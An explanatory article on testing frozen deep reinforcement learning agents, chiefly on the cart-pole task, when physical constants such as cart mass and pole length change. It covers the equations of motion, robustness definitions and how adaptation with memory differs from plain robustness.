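# Testing deep reinforcement learning agents under changed physical parameters

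## Testing a trained agent in a simulator whose physics has changed

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control something by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where failures don't damage a real robot. Every simulator contains physical constants, such as masses, lengths, friction coefficients and the strength of gravity. The learning program, called the agent, usually trains with a single value of each. To find out how much the agent depends on those values, researchers change them after training and run the same agent again.

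In a simple example, an agent has learned to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left and right along a track, and it does this perfectly in every episode. A tester then doubles the length of the pole, changes nothing else, and runs the agent again without further training. The agent receives the same kinds of readings and responds to them as it learned to, but the longer pole moves differently under the same pushes. The agent may still keep the pole upright, or it may drop it within seconds.

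Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, trained agents at the standard pole length, then ran them at eight lengths from a quarter of the standard to double, with 20 episodes per length and three separately trained copies of each agent. The best of their ordinary agents averaged between about 330 and 480 out of a possible 500, depending on the length, while an agent from a method designed to withstand such changes stayed near 500 throughout. The eight lengths include the standard one, so the ordinary agents apparently fell a little short of 500 even there. With only three copies of each agent, each trained for only 500 episodes, the results don't establish precisely how much a well-trained agent's score would fall when the pole length changes.

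### The cart-pole task

This balancing task, the cart-pole, is older than deep learning. The usual version follows a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson. Two years later, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto used pole balancing to study how learning programs train and adapt. Most researchers now take the task from Gymnasium, an open-source library with a standard interface between tasks and training algorithms (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024).

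The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, part of Gymnasium's documentation, sets out the rules. The track is frictionless and the hinge has no motor, so the agent can influence the pole only by moving the cart. At each step, the agent receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It must then push the cart left or right, always with the same fixed force. Every step, including the last, earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12° from vertical, when the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps. All four values start at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole begins nearly upright.

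A perfect score is therefore 500, and the documentation gives 475 as the threshold for success. *Emergent Models* (2026) gives an average of about 20 to 25 for an agent that pushes at random. Older papers often use the first version of the task, which stops at 200 steps and has a threshold of 195, a score that would be poor in the current version.

The documentation page leaves out the physical constants, which sit in the source code. A copy of the Gymnasium file that the GitHub user jeremybk21 (2023) posted, with a modified action space, has these defaults:

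| Constant | Name in the code | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | gravity | 9.8 m/s² |
| Mass of the cart | masscart | 1.0 kg |
| Mass of the pole | masspole | 0.1 kg |
| Half the length of the pole | length | 0.5 m |
| Strength of a push | force_mag | 10 N |
| Time between steps | tau | 0.02 s |

*CARL* (2021), a library of standard tasks with adjustable physics, lists the same six values. At 0.02 seconds per step, a full episode covers ten seconds of simulated time.

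The length in the fourth row is easy to misread. According to a comment in the code, "length" is "actually half the pole's length", so the standard pole is 1 metre long. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control with Active Uncertainty Reduction* (2019) gives it as 1 metre, but *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and the table in CARL give a default pole length of 0.5. A "pole length of 1.0" can therefore mean the standard pole in one paper and a pole twice as long in another. Reporting lengths as multiples of the default avoids this confusion.

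Gymnasium's documented options for cart-pole control the display, an alternative reward and the range of starting positions, but not the masses or lengths, so a tester has to overwrite those constants in the program. In the 2023 copy, the program adds the masses of the cart and pole once, when it creates the task, and the formula for the motion uses that stored total instead of the cart's mass. Setting masscart to 2 after creating the task therefore doesn't affect the motion, and the agent will score exactly as it did before and wrongly appear robust to the change. Overwriting "length" alone also fails, because the program stores the product of the pole's mass and half-length, and the simulation will combine the new length with a product calculated from the old one. The tester has to recompute both stored numbers after every change.

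### The terms of reinforcement learning

The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* page shows the loop every agent follows: it observes, acts, receives a reward, and repeats until the episode ends. The *state* is the information the simulator uses to compute what happens next. In the cart-pole, the state is the four numbers the agent observes, but in other tasks the agent may observe only part of it. The *action* is what the agent does at that step. The *transition rule* gives the next state from the current state and action or, if chance is involved, the probability of each possible next state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode.

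A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning the policy depends on a neural network, and a *training run* consists of many episodes during which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the return. The initial weights, the starting positions and the actions the agent tries out all depend on chance, and the *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed give different policies. Both may reach 500 on the cart-pole, even if one keeps the cart near the middle of the track and the other lets it drift towards the edge.

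Six training algorithms turn up again and again in the experiments:

- DQN (deep Q-network) learns to predict the return that will follow each available action and picks the action with the highest prediction. It needs a finite list of actions, which the cart-pole has.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy, the actor, together with a second network, the critic, whose predictions of the return guide the actor's updates.
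- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves the policy directly from fresh episodes and limits how far each update can move it.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) extends the idea of DQN to continuous actions, such as motor torques, with a second network that learns to output the action with the highest predicted return.
- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) is DDPG with two predictors, of which it uses the lower, because a single predictor tends to overrate actions. It also updates the policy less often.
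- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy with some randomness in it, and counts that randomness as a benefit alongside the return.

### The return surface

A *setting*, written ξ (xi), is one complete choice of values for the physical constants under study. For cart mass, pole mass and pole half-length, the default cart-pole has the setting ξ = (1.0, 0.1, 0.5), and doubling the pole's length gives ξ = (1.0, 0.1, 1.0). The *nominal setting* is the default, at which an ordinary agent trains. The symbol comes from the literature on randomised simulators. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) calls the constants "domain parameters", and other researchers call them the "context".

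The transition rule depends on the setting ξ, which is the set of values of the physical constants. Under setting ξ, p_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. For example, the same push on a pole at the same angle leads to a different next state if the pole is longer. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats a simulator as a family of decision problems, one for each ξ.

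The expected return of a policy π at a setting ξ is

J(π, ξ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ], with aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ ~ p_ξ(· | sₜ, aₜ).

Here r₁ to r_T are the rewards of one episode, E is the average over all the chance events in it, and the two conditions mean that the policy supplies the actions and the simulator supplies the states. Muratore and colleagues use a slightly more general form that gives later rewards less weight and lets the starting positions and the reward rule vary with ξ as well. For the cart-pole, the plain sum is enough, and changing a mass or length does not affect the starting positions or the reward rule.

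For a fixed policy π, J(π, ξ) varies only with the setting ξ. Its graph is a curve if only the pole length changes, and a surface if the cart mass changes too. The height at each point is the return, which cannot exceed 500 on the cart-pole.

Experimenters estimate this surface point by point, because nobody can work it out from the network's weights alone. They train an agent at the nominal setting and freeze its weights. They then set the simulator to some ξ, run a number of episodes, average the returns, and repeat for the next ξ. Such a series of tests is called a *sweep*. They freeze the weights because, if the agent kept learning, the average would depend both on how well the old policy copes with the changed physics and on how fast the agent can learn a new one.

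The number of episodes run at each physics setting varies widely. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the torso mass and friction of a simulated hopping robot and runs 20 episodes for each of five seeds. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports 10,000 episodes for every policy at each of nine combinations of mass and friction, because it aims to certify that a policy fails in fewer than 5% of episodes, which takes far more data than estimating a rough average.

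In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) trained a SAC agent on Pendulum, a task in which the agent swings a rod upright and holds it there. They then varied one quantity at a time from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default, with 10 test episodes for each value. How performance changed depended on the quantity. Changes to the maximum starting angle or starting velocity made almost no difference. The agent struggled with very short and very long rods, with a fairly smooth transition in between. It also did badly when the cap on the rod's speed was below 0.7 times the default, but improved abruptly above that point. Testing only at half the default cap and at the default would have shown the drop in performance but not where it begins.

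Even an agent that has mastered the task can earn a lower return when the physics changes, because an ordinary policy has no input for ξ. The cart-pole's length, for example, can't be inferred from a single reading of its four state variables, so the policy responds to the same reading in the same way whatever the length. Benjamins and colleagues show that, for two different settings, either one policy is optimal at both or there is at least one state in which they require different actions. In the second case, no policy that responds to the state alone can be optimal at both. The first case is just as important for reading a sweep, because it means that a frozen policy need not lose anything when the physics changes.

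### Why researchers test away from the nominal setting

The practical reason for changing the physics is that a simulator never matches the real machine. Muratore and colleagues write that simulators are based on models and are "hence inevitably imperfect". They trace the errors to physical effects that the model omits, badly estimated constants, and the division of continuous time into steps. In one of their examples, simulators often underestimate friction, and a policy trained with too little friction may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

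In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap is the difference in expected return when the same policy runs in both, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. If the policy tolerates the mismatch, the performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, so they do not regard a perfect simulator as necessary. But the effects of a small mismatch can also grow. *Physical AI* (2026) describes how an early mistake carries a robot into a situation outside its training, where its next action is worse, and so on.

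A sweep allows researchers to study part of this without a robot. Suppose an engineer knows the mass of a cart only to within 20%. She can run the frozen policy at settings across that range and see how much return she would lose if the true mass were near one end. This takes little effort and puts no hardware at risk. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that some physical properties also shift over time, and a sweep can test the policy against those changes too. However, a sweep varies only constants the simulator already has. Their survey also lists links that bend under load and batteries whose voltage sags during fast movements, and a simulator with no equations for these effects cannot reproduce them at any setting of ξ.

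The other reason to test under changed physics applies even outside robotics. An agent's score at the nominal setting does not determine its score at other settings, yet most researchers long reported only the nominal score. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) observed that researchers commonly trained and evaluated deep reinforcement learning agents on one fixed environment. Rankings made that way can mislead. In the cart-pole experiment of *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), all agents trained at the nominal pole length of 0.75 and then ran for 200 episodes at other lengths. Robust DQN, a version of DQN designed for the worst case, was too cautious at 0.75 but held up when the length changed. DQN-UBE, which uses estimates of its own uncertainty to guide exploration, was the most sensitive of the agents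 to a change in length.

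## What cart mass and pole length do to the cart-pole

A heavier cart mainly weakens the effect of the agent's pushes, and a longer pole slows all of the pole's motion. Both effects follow from the equation the simulator uses to move the pole.

### The equation of motion

In the copy of Gymnasium's file that jeremybk21 posted, the program computes the pole's angular acceleration at each step as

θ'' = [ g sin θ − cos θ · (F + m l θ'² sin θ) / M ] / [ l (4/3 − m cos² θ / M) ].

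Here θ is the pole's lean in radians, positive to the right, θ' is its angular velocity and θ'' its angular acceleration. F is the push on the cart (+10 N to the right, −10 N to the left), g is gravity, m is the pole's mass, M is the combined mass of cart and pole, and l is half the pole's length. A comment in the code cites Florian's 2007 technical report, *Correct Equations for the Dynamics of the Cart-Pole System*, which corrects errors in the commonly used equations, including those of the 1983 paper. The same formula appears in aai-institute's *Source code for training_classical_control.inverted_pendulum*, a modified version that takes the full pole length as input and halves it.

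An episode ends at a lean of 12°, or 0.21 radians, so the pole never gets far from upright. That permits a simpler equation. For small angles sin θ is nearly θ, cos θ is nearly 1, and the term with θ'² is negligible: at 12° and one radian per second it amounts to about 0.01 N, against a push of 10 N. The University of Siena's *Pend model* makes the same three approximations for a pendulum on a motorised cart. Replacing an equation by its straight-line approximation near one point is called linearising it, and here the result is

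θ'' = (gθ − F/M) / ( l (4/3 − m/M) ).

The term gθ represents gravity tipping the pole further in the direction it already leans. The term F/M is approximately the cart's acceleration from the push. It has a minus sign because a cart that accelerates to the right leaves the top of the pole behind, tipping the pole to the left.

The denominator represents how strongly the pole resists turning. Its 4/3 comes from treating the pole as a uniform rod. If all the mass sat at a single point a distance l from the hinge, the 4/3 would become 1. Xu and Tran (2025) make this simplification in one of the two models in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*. The small correction m/M arises because the cart can move. A pole falling to the right pushes the cart to the left, which makes the pole fall slightly faster.

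Pole length appears only in the denominator, where it divides both the gravity term and the push term. Cart mass has its effect mostly through F/M and does not appear in the gravity term.

### How fast the pole falls and how hard a push acts

If nobody pushes the cart, the linearised equation reduces to θ'' = λ²θ, where the growth rate λ is √( g / (l(4/3 − m/M)) ). The lean grows roughly like e^(λt). For the default cart-pole, M is 1.1 kg and the denominator is 0.5 × (1.333 − 0.091) = 0.621, so λ = √(9.8/0.621) = 3.97 per second. A pole released at rest with a lean of 1° reaches 12° in 0.80 seconds, or 40 steps. A 10 N push gives an upright pole an angular acceleration of (10/1.1)/0.621 = 14.6 radians per second squared.

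Doubling the pole's length doubles the denominator, which lowers the growth rate by a factor of √2 to 2.81 per second and halves the effect of the push to 7.3. The same fall then takes 57 steps. With a 10 kg cart and the original pole, the growth rate is 3.85 per second, so the pole falls almost as fast as it does with the original cart, but the push has only about a tenth of its original effect.

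Whether a push can still save a leaning pole depends on a third quantity. Setting θ' and θ'' to zero in the full equation gives the lean at which a steady push exactly balances gravity:

tan θ = F / (Mg).

A motionless pole that leans further than the balance lean will fall even if the agent pushes in the right direction at every step. By default, the balance lean is about 43°, and the pole never reaches it because the episode ends at 12°. With a 10 kg cart, it is 5.8°. If a motionless pole leans between 5.8° and 12° on that cart, the episode continues and the agent still earns rewards, but it can no longer keep the pole from falling. The balance lean drops to 12° at a cart mass of about 4.7 kg.

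| Change from the default | Growth rate λ (per second) | Effect of a 10 N push (rad/s²) | Balance lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 14.6 | 43° |
| Pole length × 2 | 2.81 | 7.3 | 43° |
| Cart mass × 2 | 3.90 | 7.4 | 26° |
| Pole mass × 2 | 4.10 | 14.3 | 40° |
| Pole length × 10 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 43° |
| Cart mass × 10 | 3.85 | 1.5 | 5.8° |
| Pole mass × 10 | 4.85 | 12.0 | 27° |

The same percentage change can affect the dynamics very differently depending on the parameter. Doubling the pole's mass hardly matters, because the pole is much lighter than the cart. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* scales cart mass, pole length and pole mass from 0.1 to 10 times their defaults. Over that range, the effect of a push varies about 80-fold with cart mass and 100-fold with pole length, but only by about a quarter with pole mass. A tenfold change in pole mass is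 therefore a much easier test of a policy than a tenfold change in cart mass.

The 10 kg cart doesn't make the task hopeless. For a pole that is already moving, the small-angle equation gives the condition for rescue as

θ + θ'/λ < F/(Mg),

where the pole leans to the right and the agent pushes right. Starting values never exceed 0.05 radians and 0.05 radians per second, which together count as an effective lean of 3.6°. That is still inside the 5.8°, and even in the worst case a steady push of about a quarter of a second would bring the pole back under control. A policy from the default cart may never have needed to be so prompt. It could let the pole reach 7° and recover easily in training, then do exactly the same with the heavy cart and lose.

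### Parameters that merge or cancel

The push and the two masses appear in the full equation and in the formula for the cart's acceleration only as the ratios F/M and m/M, so doubling the push and both masses together changes nothing. Because m/M is small, the push and the total mass act almost as one parameter. Halving the push to 5 N leaves the growth rate at 3.97 and cuts the effect of the push to 7.3. Doubling the total mass instead, with a 2.1 kg cart, gives 3.90 and 7.1.

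*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) describes the cart-pole with five variables: gravity, cart mass, pole length, pole mass and the strength of the push. Each has its own line in the code, but changing the cart mass has much the same effect as changing the strength of the push. Most test points in a grid over these two variables are therefore redundant, and testing a policy against both changes shows little more than testing it against either one.

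Changes can also cancel, because a longer pole weakens the effect of a push and a stronger push restores it. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained agents with pushes of 7 to 13 N and pole lengths of 0.45 to 0.55. One agent, whose network limits how much information it passes on from each observation, scored above 195 out of 200 in all six combinations of pushes of 80 and 160 N with lengths of 1.7, 3.4 and 6.8. If those lengths are half-lengths, as the training range suggests, two of the six combinations are milder than they look. At 80 N with a length of 3.4, or 160 N with 6.8, a push turns the pole only 18% harder than it does by default, and the pole falls much more slowly. But the agent also scored above 195 at 160 N with 1.7, where a push has nearly five times its default effect.

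### A controller that ignores length and fails on mass

How a fixed policy responds to such changes is easiest to see with a policy simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a controller sets the force to

F = k₁θ + k₂θ',

so that it pushes towards the side the pole leans to, harder for a larger lean and harder still if the pole is falling quickly. Unlike the standard agent it can choose any force. Writing D for the denominator l(4/3 − m/M) and substituting this force into the linearised equation gives

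θ'' = − (k₂ / (MD)) θ' − ((k₁/M − g) / D) θ.

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring with friction. The pole settles upright if both brackets are positive, which requires k₂ > 0 and k₁ > Mg. If k₁ is too small, the spring term pushes the pole away from upright and it falls, however large k₂ is.

The second condition means that the controller must supply more force than it takes to hold the pole at a small lean θ. To hold that lean, the cart must accelerate at gθ, which takes a force of Mgθ for a total mass M. The controller supplies k₁θ, so k₁ must exceed Mg. Pole length doesn't appear in the condition because the torques on the pole from gravity and from the cart's acceleration are both proportional to it, so it cancels.

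With k₁ = 15 newtons per radian, the default cart-pole needs 10.78 and the controller has a comfortable margin. It keeps the pole up until M reaches 15/9.8 = 1.53 kg, which means a cart of about 1.43 kg. The same condition gives its limits for the other constants:

- Gravity can rise by 39%.
- The pole's mass can grow to 5.3 times the default.
- The controller's actual force can drop to 72% of what it asks for.
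- The pole can have any length, though a longer one sways for longer before it settles.

A sweep over pole length would make this controller look perfectly robust, and a sweep over cart mass would make it look fragile.

The controller also fails abruptly, with the return going from perfect to poor as the cart gains little more than half a kilogram. With k₂ = 3, an endless track, and a pole that starts at rest leaning 0.05 radians, the controller balances the pole for all 500 steps if the cart is lighter than 1.43 kg. At 1.5 kg the pole passes 12° after roughly 350 steps, and at 2 kg after about 70.

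*Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* instead models the loss of return as a straight line in the distance between the training value and the test value. It justifies assuming smoothness by noting that a small physical change usually means a small change in the best action. This holds for the cart-pole, where the force needed to hold a given lean rises by only 7% between 1.4 and 1.5 kg. But the controller applies slightly too little force at every step, so the lean keeps growing. The paper acknowledges that its measured cart-pole curves may not look strictly linear, and it uses the line to decide which settings to train on next. A rough fit may be enough for that, but a straight line could be badly wrong about where a particular frozen policy will fail.

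### What the simple controller leaves out

The largest omission is the cart's position. The controller responds only to the pole, so once the pole is upright it stops pushing and lets the cart roll. From the same starting lean, the default cart ends up rolling at about 0.35 metres per second and leaves the track after about seven seconds. A 1.4 kg cart, still light enough for the controller to keep the pole up, leaves after little more than three. In the real task, the return would therefore already be falling before the cart's mass reached 1.43 kg, and a tester who recorded only the score would not know that the episodes ended because the cart left the track.

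A controller that also steers the cart back to the middle needs two more terms:

F = k₁θ + k₂θ' + k₃x + k₄x',

where x is the cart's position and x' its velocity. The same kind of analysis now gives k₁ > Mg + (4/3) l k₃ as one of several conditions, and pole length is back. For example, the controller with k₁ = 30, k₂ = 8, k₃ = 1 and k₄ = 2 balances the default pole and keeps the cart centred. By the linearised equations it fails once the cart's mass exceeds about 2.1 times the default, or once the pole's length exceeds about 3.6 times the default. Returning the cart to the middle means first tipping the pole that way, and a long pole tips too slowly for a controller with these settings, which therefore swings further each time. So the indifference to length belonged to the first controller, and the cart-pole itself doesn't guarantee it.

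Xu and Tran found a similar dependence on the controller in a detailed model of a laboratory pendulum that included a motor and friction. They ranked twelve physical constants by how strongly each affected the motion. Without control, pole length and gravity dominated. With a neural-network controller trained on the detailed model, length came first and cart mass sixth. With a network trained on a simplified model, length came sixth and cart mass ninth. The ranks may not carry over to Gymnasium's frictionless cart, but they show that a tester can't predict from the physics alone which constant will matter most to a trained policy.

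The analysis also leaves out time steps. The simulator holds each push for 0.02 seconds, and the controller can't adjust it during that time. This is harmless for the default pole, but a very short pole moves so quickly that the correction overshoots before the next reading. For this reason, the first controller, with k₂ = 3, fails when the half-length drops below about 2.2 cm, a twenty-third of the default.

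The same effect can make a lighter system harder to control. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested controllers that choose how long to wait between actions. A classical controller, which calculated its waiting times from the nominal mass, failed on the cart-pole when the true mass was 0.7 times that value, because the system moved faster than predicted. A learned controller, with a safety filter that could override it, stayed stable by acting more often, reducing its average interval by 37% to 0.201 seconds. At 1.3 times the nominal mass, the interval returned to its value at the nominal mass.

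Finally, the standard agent can't vary its force or skip a push, so it can only imitate a gentle push by alternating between left and right. The 10 N cap on force matters most for heavy carts. However it is tuned, the first controller would need a k₁ above 99 to hold a pole on a 10 kg cart, so it would require more than 10 N by the time the pole leaned 5.8°.

### Whether long poles are harder

Researchers appear to disagree about how pole length affects difficulty. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, class light, long and low-gravity cart-poles as easier and heavy, short and high-gravity ones as harder. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, chose pole length for their main experiment because short and long poles "each present distinct failure modes", whereas for gravity or the strength of the push usually only one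 extreme causes trouble.

The equations give some support to both. If the pole's length doubles and the masses stay the same, every motion of the default system is still possible, but it takes √2 times as long and the cart covers twice the distance. This holds for the full equations, apart from the time steps. The agent has more time to react, and its steps of 0.02 seconds are finer relative to the motion. But the track still ends 2.4 units from the middle, so it is half as wide relative to the movements the agent has to make.

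A short pole has the opposite effects. The cart has plenty of track, but the pole falls fast and each push changes its motion a lot. At a quarter of the default length, the shortest that Ghosh and colleagues tested, one push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 1.2 radians per second, compared with 0.3 at the default length. The pole then turns by about 1.3° in the next step.

Long poles pose a further problem for a frozen policy. In the condition for rescue, angular velocity has a weight of 1/λ, which is 0.25 seconds for the default pole and 0.36 seconds for one twice as long. An upright pole moving at half a radian per second is in as much danger as a motionless pole leaning 7° if it has the default length, and 10° if it is twice as long. The agent receives the same reading in both cases. A policy that has learned to weigh angular velocity for the default pole will therefore tend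 to give it too little weight on the long pole and correct too late, even though a policy trained on the long pole might balance it easily.

Mráz and Biedenkapp's results fit this explanation. They trained PPO agents on a range of pole lengths, drawing one length for each episode, and tested them on lengths inside and outside the range. On poles longer than any in training, the return tended to peak early and then decline around the middle of training, as the policy specialised. The physics of the long poles stayed the same throughout, so the decline must have come from changes in the policy. Misjudged angular velocity may not be the cause, though, because a policy can also specialise in how it uses the track. Recording whether each episode ended with a fallen pole or with the cart off the track would help to distinguish these two causes.

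## What counts as robustness to changed parameters

A frozen policy is robust to changed parameters if it keeps its return when the transition rule changes through ξ. More exactly, a policy π is robust over a set of settings Ξ, with tolerance ε, if

J(π, ξ₀) − J(π, ξ) ≤ ε for every ξ in Ξ,

where ξ₀ is the nominal setting. The readings, the available actions, the reward rule and the starting positions all stay as they were.

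A claim of robustness therefore needs a parameter range and a tolerance. On an endless track, the simple controller that fails above a cart mass of 1.43 kg is robust over masses from 1 to 1.4 kg with a tolerance of 25 points, but not over masses from 1 to 1.5 kg.

The agent's return at the nominal setting also has to be good. An agent that pushes the cart at random earns so little that its return can hardly fall when the cart gets heavier. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) similarly warn that a random policy is likely to have no gap between its training and test returns.

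### Noise, altered actions and outside pushes

Researchers also use "robustness" for tolerance of quite different disturbances. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a library of test tasks, sort them by where they enter the loop between agent and simulator. They call the source of a disturbance a disruptor:

- An observation-disruptor changes the state or reward that the agent receives. The pole leans 2°, say, but the agent reads 3°.
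- An action-disruptor changes the action after the agent has chosen it, so that a push to the left comes out weaker or goes to the right.
- An environment-disruptor changes the transition rule or the reward rule. A heavier cart belongs here.

Each disruptor can work in one or more of four modes. Two of them, random noise and adversarial disturbance, apply to all three disruptors. In adversarial disturbance, an opponent picks the disturbance that harms the agent most. The other two modes apply only to the environment. An "internal dynamic shift" changes the robot itself, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, while an "external disturbance" changes its surroundings through wind, friction or a second robot arm that gets in the way.

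Tests of changed parameters can fall under either of the last two modes, since a leg's mass is internal and the floor's friction is external. A single shove is also an external disturbance, but it puts the robot in an unusual state without changing ξ. Changing the starting state does much the same. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tested agents in a cooking game with extra onions or dishes placed on the counters before play began. The agents' rewards fell significantly, although the rules of the game had not changed.

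The line between an altered action and a changed parameter is less clear. If a worn motor always delivers half the commanded force, an action-disruptor that halves every push and a simulator with force_mag set to 5 N describe exactly the same cart-pole. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) offers a better distinction, based on time. In its model, noise enters the readings, motor commands and next state afresh at every step, while masses, friction constants and motor wear stay fixed, so gusty wind counts as noise and a worn motor as a changed parameter. The amount of noise is also fixed, so a tester could treat it as another coordinate of ξ.

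Random errors largely cancel over time, so a test with random noise can miss a weakness that a constant error exposes. Take the simple controller with k₁ = 15 and k₂ = 3 again, on an endless track. If the motor delivers a new random fraction of the requested force at each step, between 40% and 160%, the pole stays up, because the average force is right and the pole moves little in each 0.02-second step. If the motor delivers 60% at every step, a pole that starts 0.05 radians from vertical leans past 12° after about two seconds.

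### Settings that change during an episode

In the definition above, ξ stays fixed throughout an episode. Kirk and colleagues build this into their formal framework by setting the probability of moving from one setting to another within an episode to zero. On real machines, physical parameters can change mid-episode. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass. Friction changes abruptly once and then stays roughly constant. A battery, by contrast, drains gradually, at a rate that depends on what the robot does.

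If the parameters can change within an episode, the return also depends on the order and timing of the changes, so it no longer corresponds to a single point on the return surface. With a 2 kg cart, the simple controller fails after about 70 steps, but if the cart weighs 2 kg for only ten steps and then returns to its normal mass, the pole hardly tips. A tester can't learn the effect of such temporary changes from a sweep over fixed masses.

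Descriptions of experiments can leave it unclear whether a parameter changes within an episode or only between episodes. In one of Gu and colleagues' tasks, the gravity acting on a four-legged robot is 14.715 + 4.905 sin(0.5 i), which varies between normal gravity and twice that. They describe i as the number of the training step, but in their code it is called i_episode. If i counts steps, gravity completes a cycle about every 13 steps. If it counts episodes, gravity is constant within each one, and the robot meets a series of fixed settings.

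### Retraining at each new setting

*Reliable Policy Iteration* (Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of a study that changes gravity and masses without testing any policy under changed physics. Its algorithm replaces the rule by which DQN or DDPG learns to predict returns. The new rule is meant to keep predictions from exceeding the policy's true return, because overestimates can lead the agent to choose worse actions.

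To test whether the algorithm keeps its advantages when the physics changes, they halved or doubled gravity, cart mass or pole mass, one at a time. This gave six variants of the cart-pole and six of Inverted Pendulum, a similar task with a continuous force. They trained every algorithm from scratch on every variant, with ten seeds each. They kept the hyperparameters (values a programmer chooses before training, such as the learning rate) at the settings tuned on the unmodified tasks.

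All the algorithms performed fairly steadily across the variants. On the cart-pole, the DQN version of Reliable Policy Iteration beat DQN and its refinement Double DQN, and matched PPO. On Inverted Pendulum, the DDPG version learned faster than TD3 and PPO and often matched DDPG.

A(ξ) denotes the policy that algorithm A produces when it trains at setting ξ. The study measures J(A(ξ), ξ), whereas a sweep measures J(A(ξ₀), ξ). Each policy in the study runs only under the physics it trained on, so the result concerns the stability of the learning algorithm, not a policy's tolerance of changed physics. Eshwar and colleagues describe the experiment as "testing algorithm generalization", but their subtitle refers to "performance robustness" across "environment perturbations", so someone who reads only the subtitle could easily mistake the experiment for a sweep.

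The two quantities can differ completely. With a 2 kg cart, the frozen simple controller with k₁ = 15 drops the pole, but retuning it by raising k₁ above 20.6 keeps the pole up. Steady results after retraining are less surprising than they may look, because none of the six cart-pole variants is physically close to impossible. In all six, the balance lean stays at about 25° or more, well beyond the 12° at which an episode ends.

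Eshwar and colleagues' result is useful to an engineer who plans to train a new policy for each machine and wants to avoid retuning the algorithm. Training an agent at each setting is also useful alongside a sweep, because the returns of these specialists give an idea of what is achievable at the settings where the frozen policy is tested.

### Robustness and adaptation

A policy with frozen weights can maintain its return across parameter settings in two ways. It can use behaviour that works at every setting, or it can infer the setting during the episode and change its behaviour to suit, which researchers usually call adaptation. Adaptation usually requires some form of memory, because a memoryless policy responds to the same state in the same way at every setting.

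Biedenkapp illustrates the problem with a toy example. The setting and the action are each either 0 or 1, and the agent earns a point when they differ. If both settings are equally common, a memoryless policy averages half a point per step whatever it does. The first action and reward reveal the setting, so a policy with memory can earn a point on every later step and loses on average only half a point per episode.

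That example changes the reward rule, but changes to the transition rule can cause the same conflict. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, reverse the motor, so that

p_c(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, c·a), with c = +1 or −1.

With c = −1, a push to the left drives the cart to the right. A memoryless policy that balances the standard cart-pole perfectly would tip the pole over in about ten steps with the motor reversed. Benad and colleagues prove that if a policy and its mirror image, which always does the opposite, can never earn more than 2Δ between them, then no memoryless policy can average more than Δ over the two motor directions. For instance, if the most they could earn together on the cart-pole were 510, no memoryless policy could average more than 255.

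*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* describes an agent that must reach a circular target whose position depends on the setting. If the possible circles overlap, the agent can head for the area they share and do nearly as well as if it knew which one was the target. If the circles are far apart, it has to visit them in turn. Most changes of mass or length are closer to the overlapping case.

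Benad and colleagues define a set of settings as non-overlapping if every memoryless policy falls short of the best achievable return by at least some fixed amount in at least one setting. Nobody can check every policy, so they label tasks partly by how well strong memoryless agents perform. The labels are therefore not independent evidence of why those agents fail.

#### How memory reveals the setting

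A common approach is to give the policy the history of states and actions as well as the current state, as *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) does. Some methods also estimate the hidden parameters explicitly from that history, which *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes as a common approach.

On the cart-pole, a policy with memory could distinguish a pole twice as long from a cart twice as heavy after a single push, without any update to its weights. One push changes the angular velocity of an upright default pole by about 0.3 radians per second. Doubling either the pole's length or the cart's mass reduces that change to about 0.15. The cart's velocity distinguishes the two cases, since it changes by about 0.2 metres per second with the long pole and by about 0.1 with the heavy cart.

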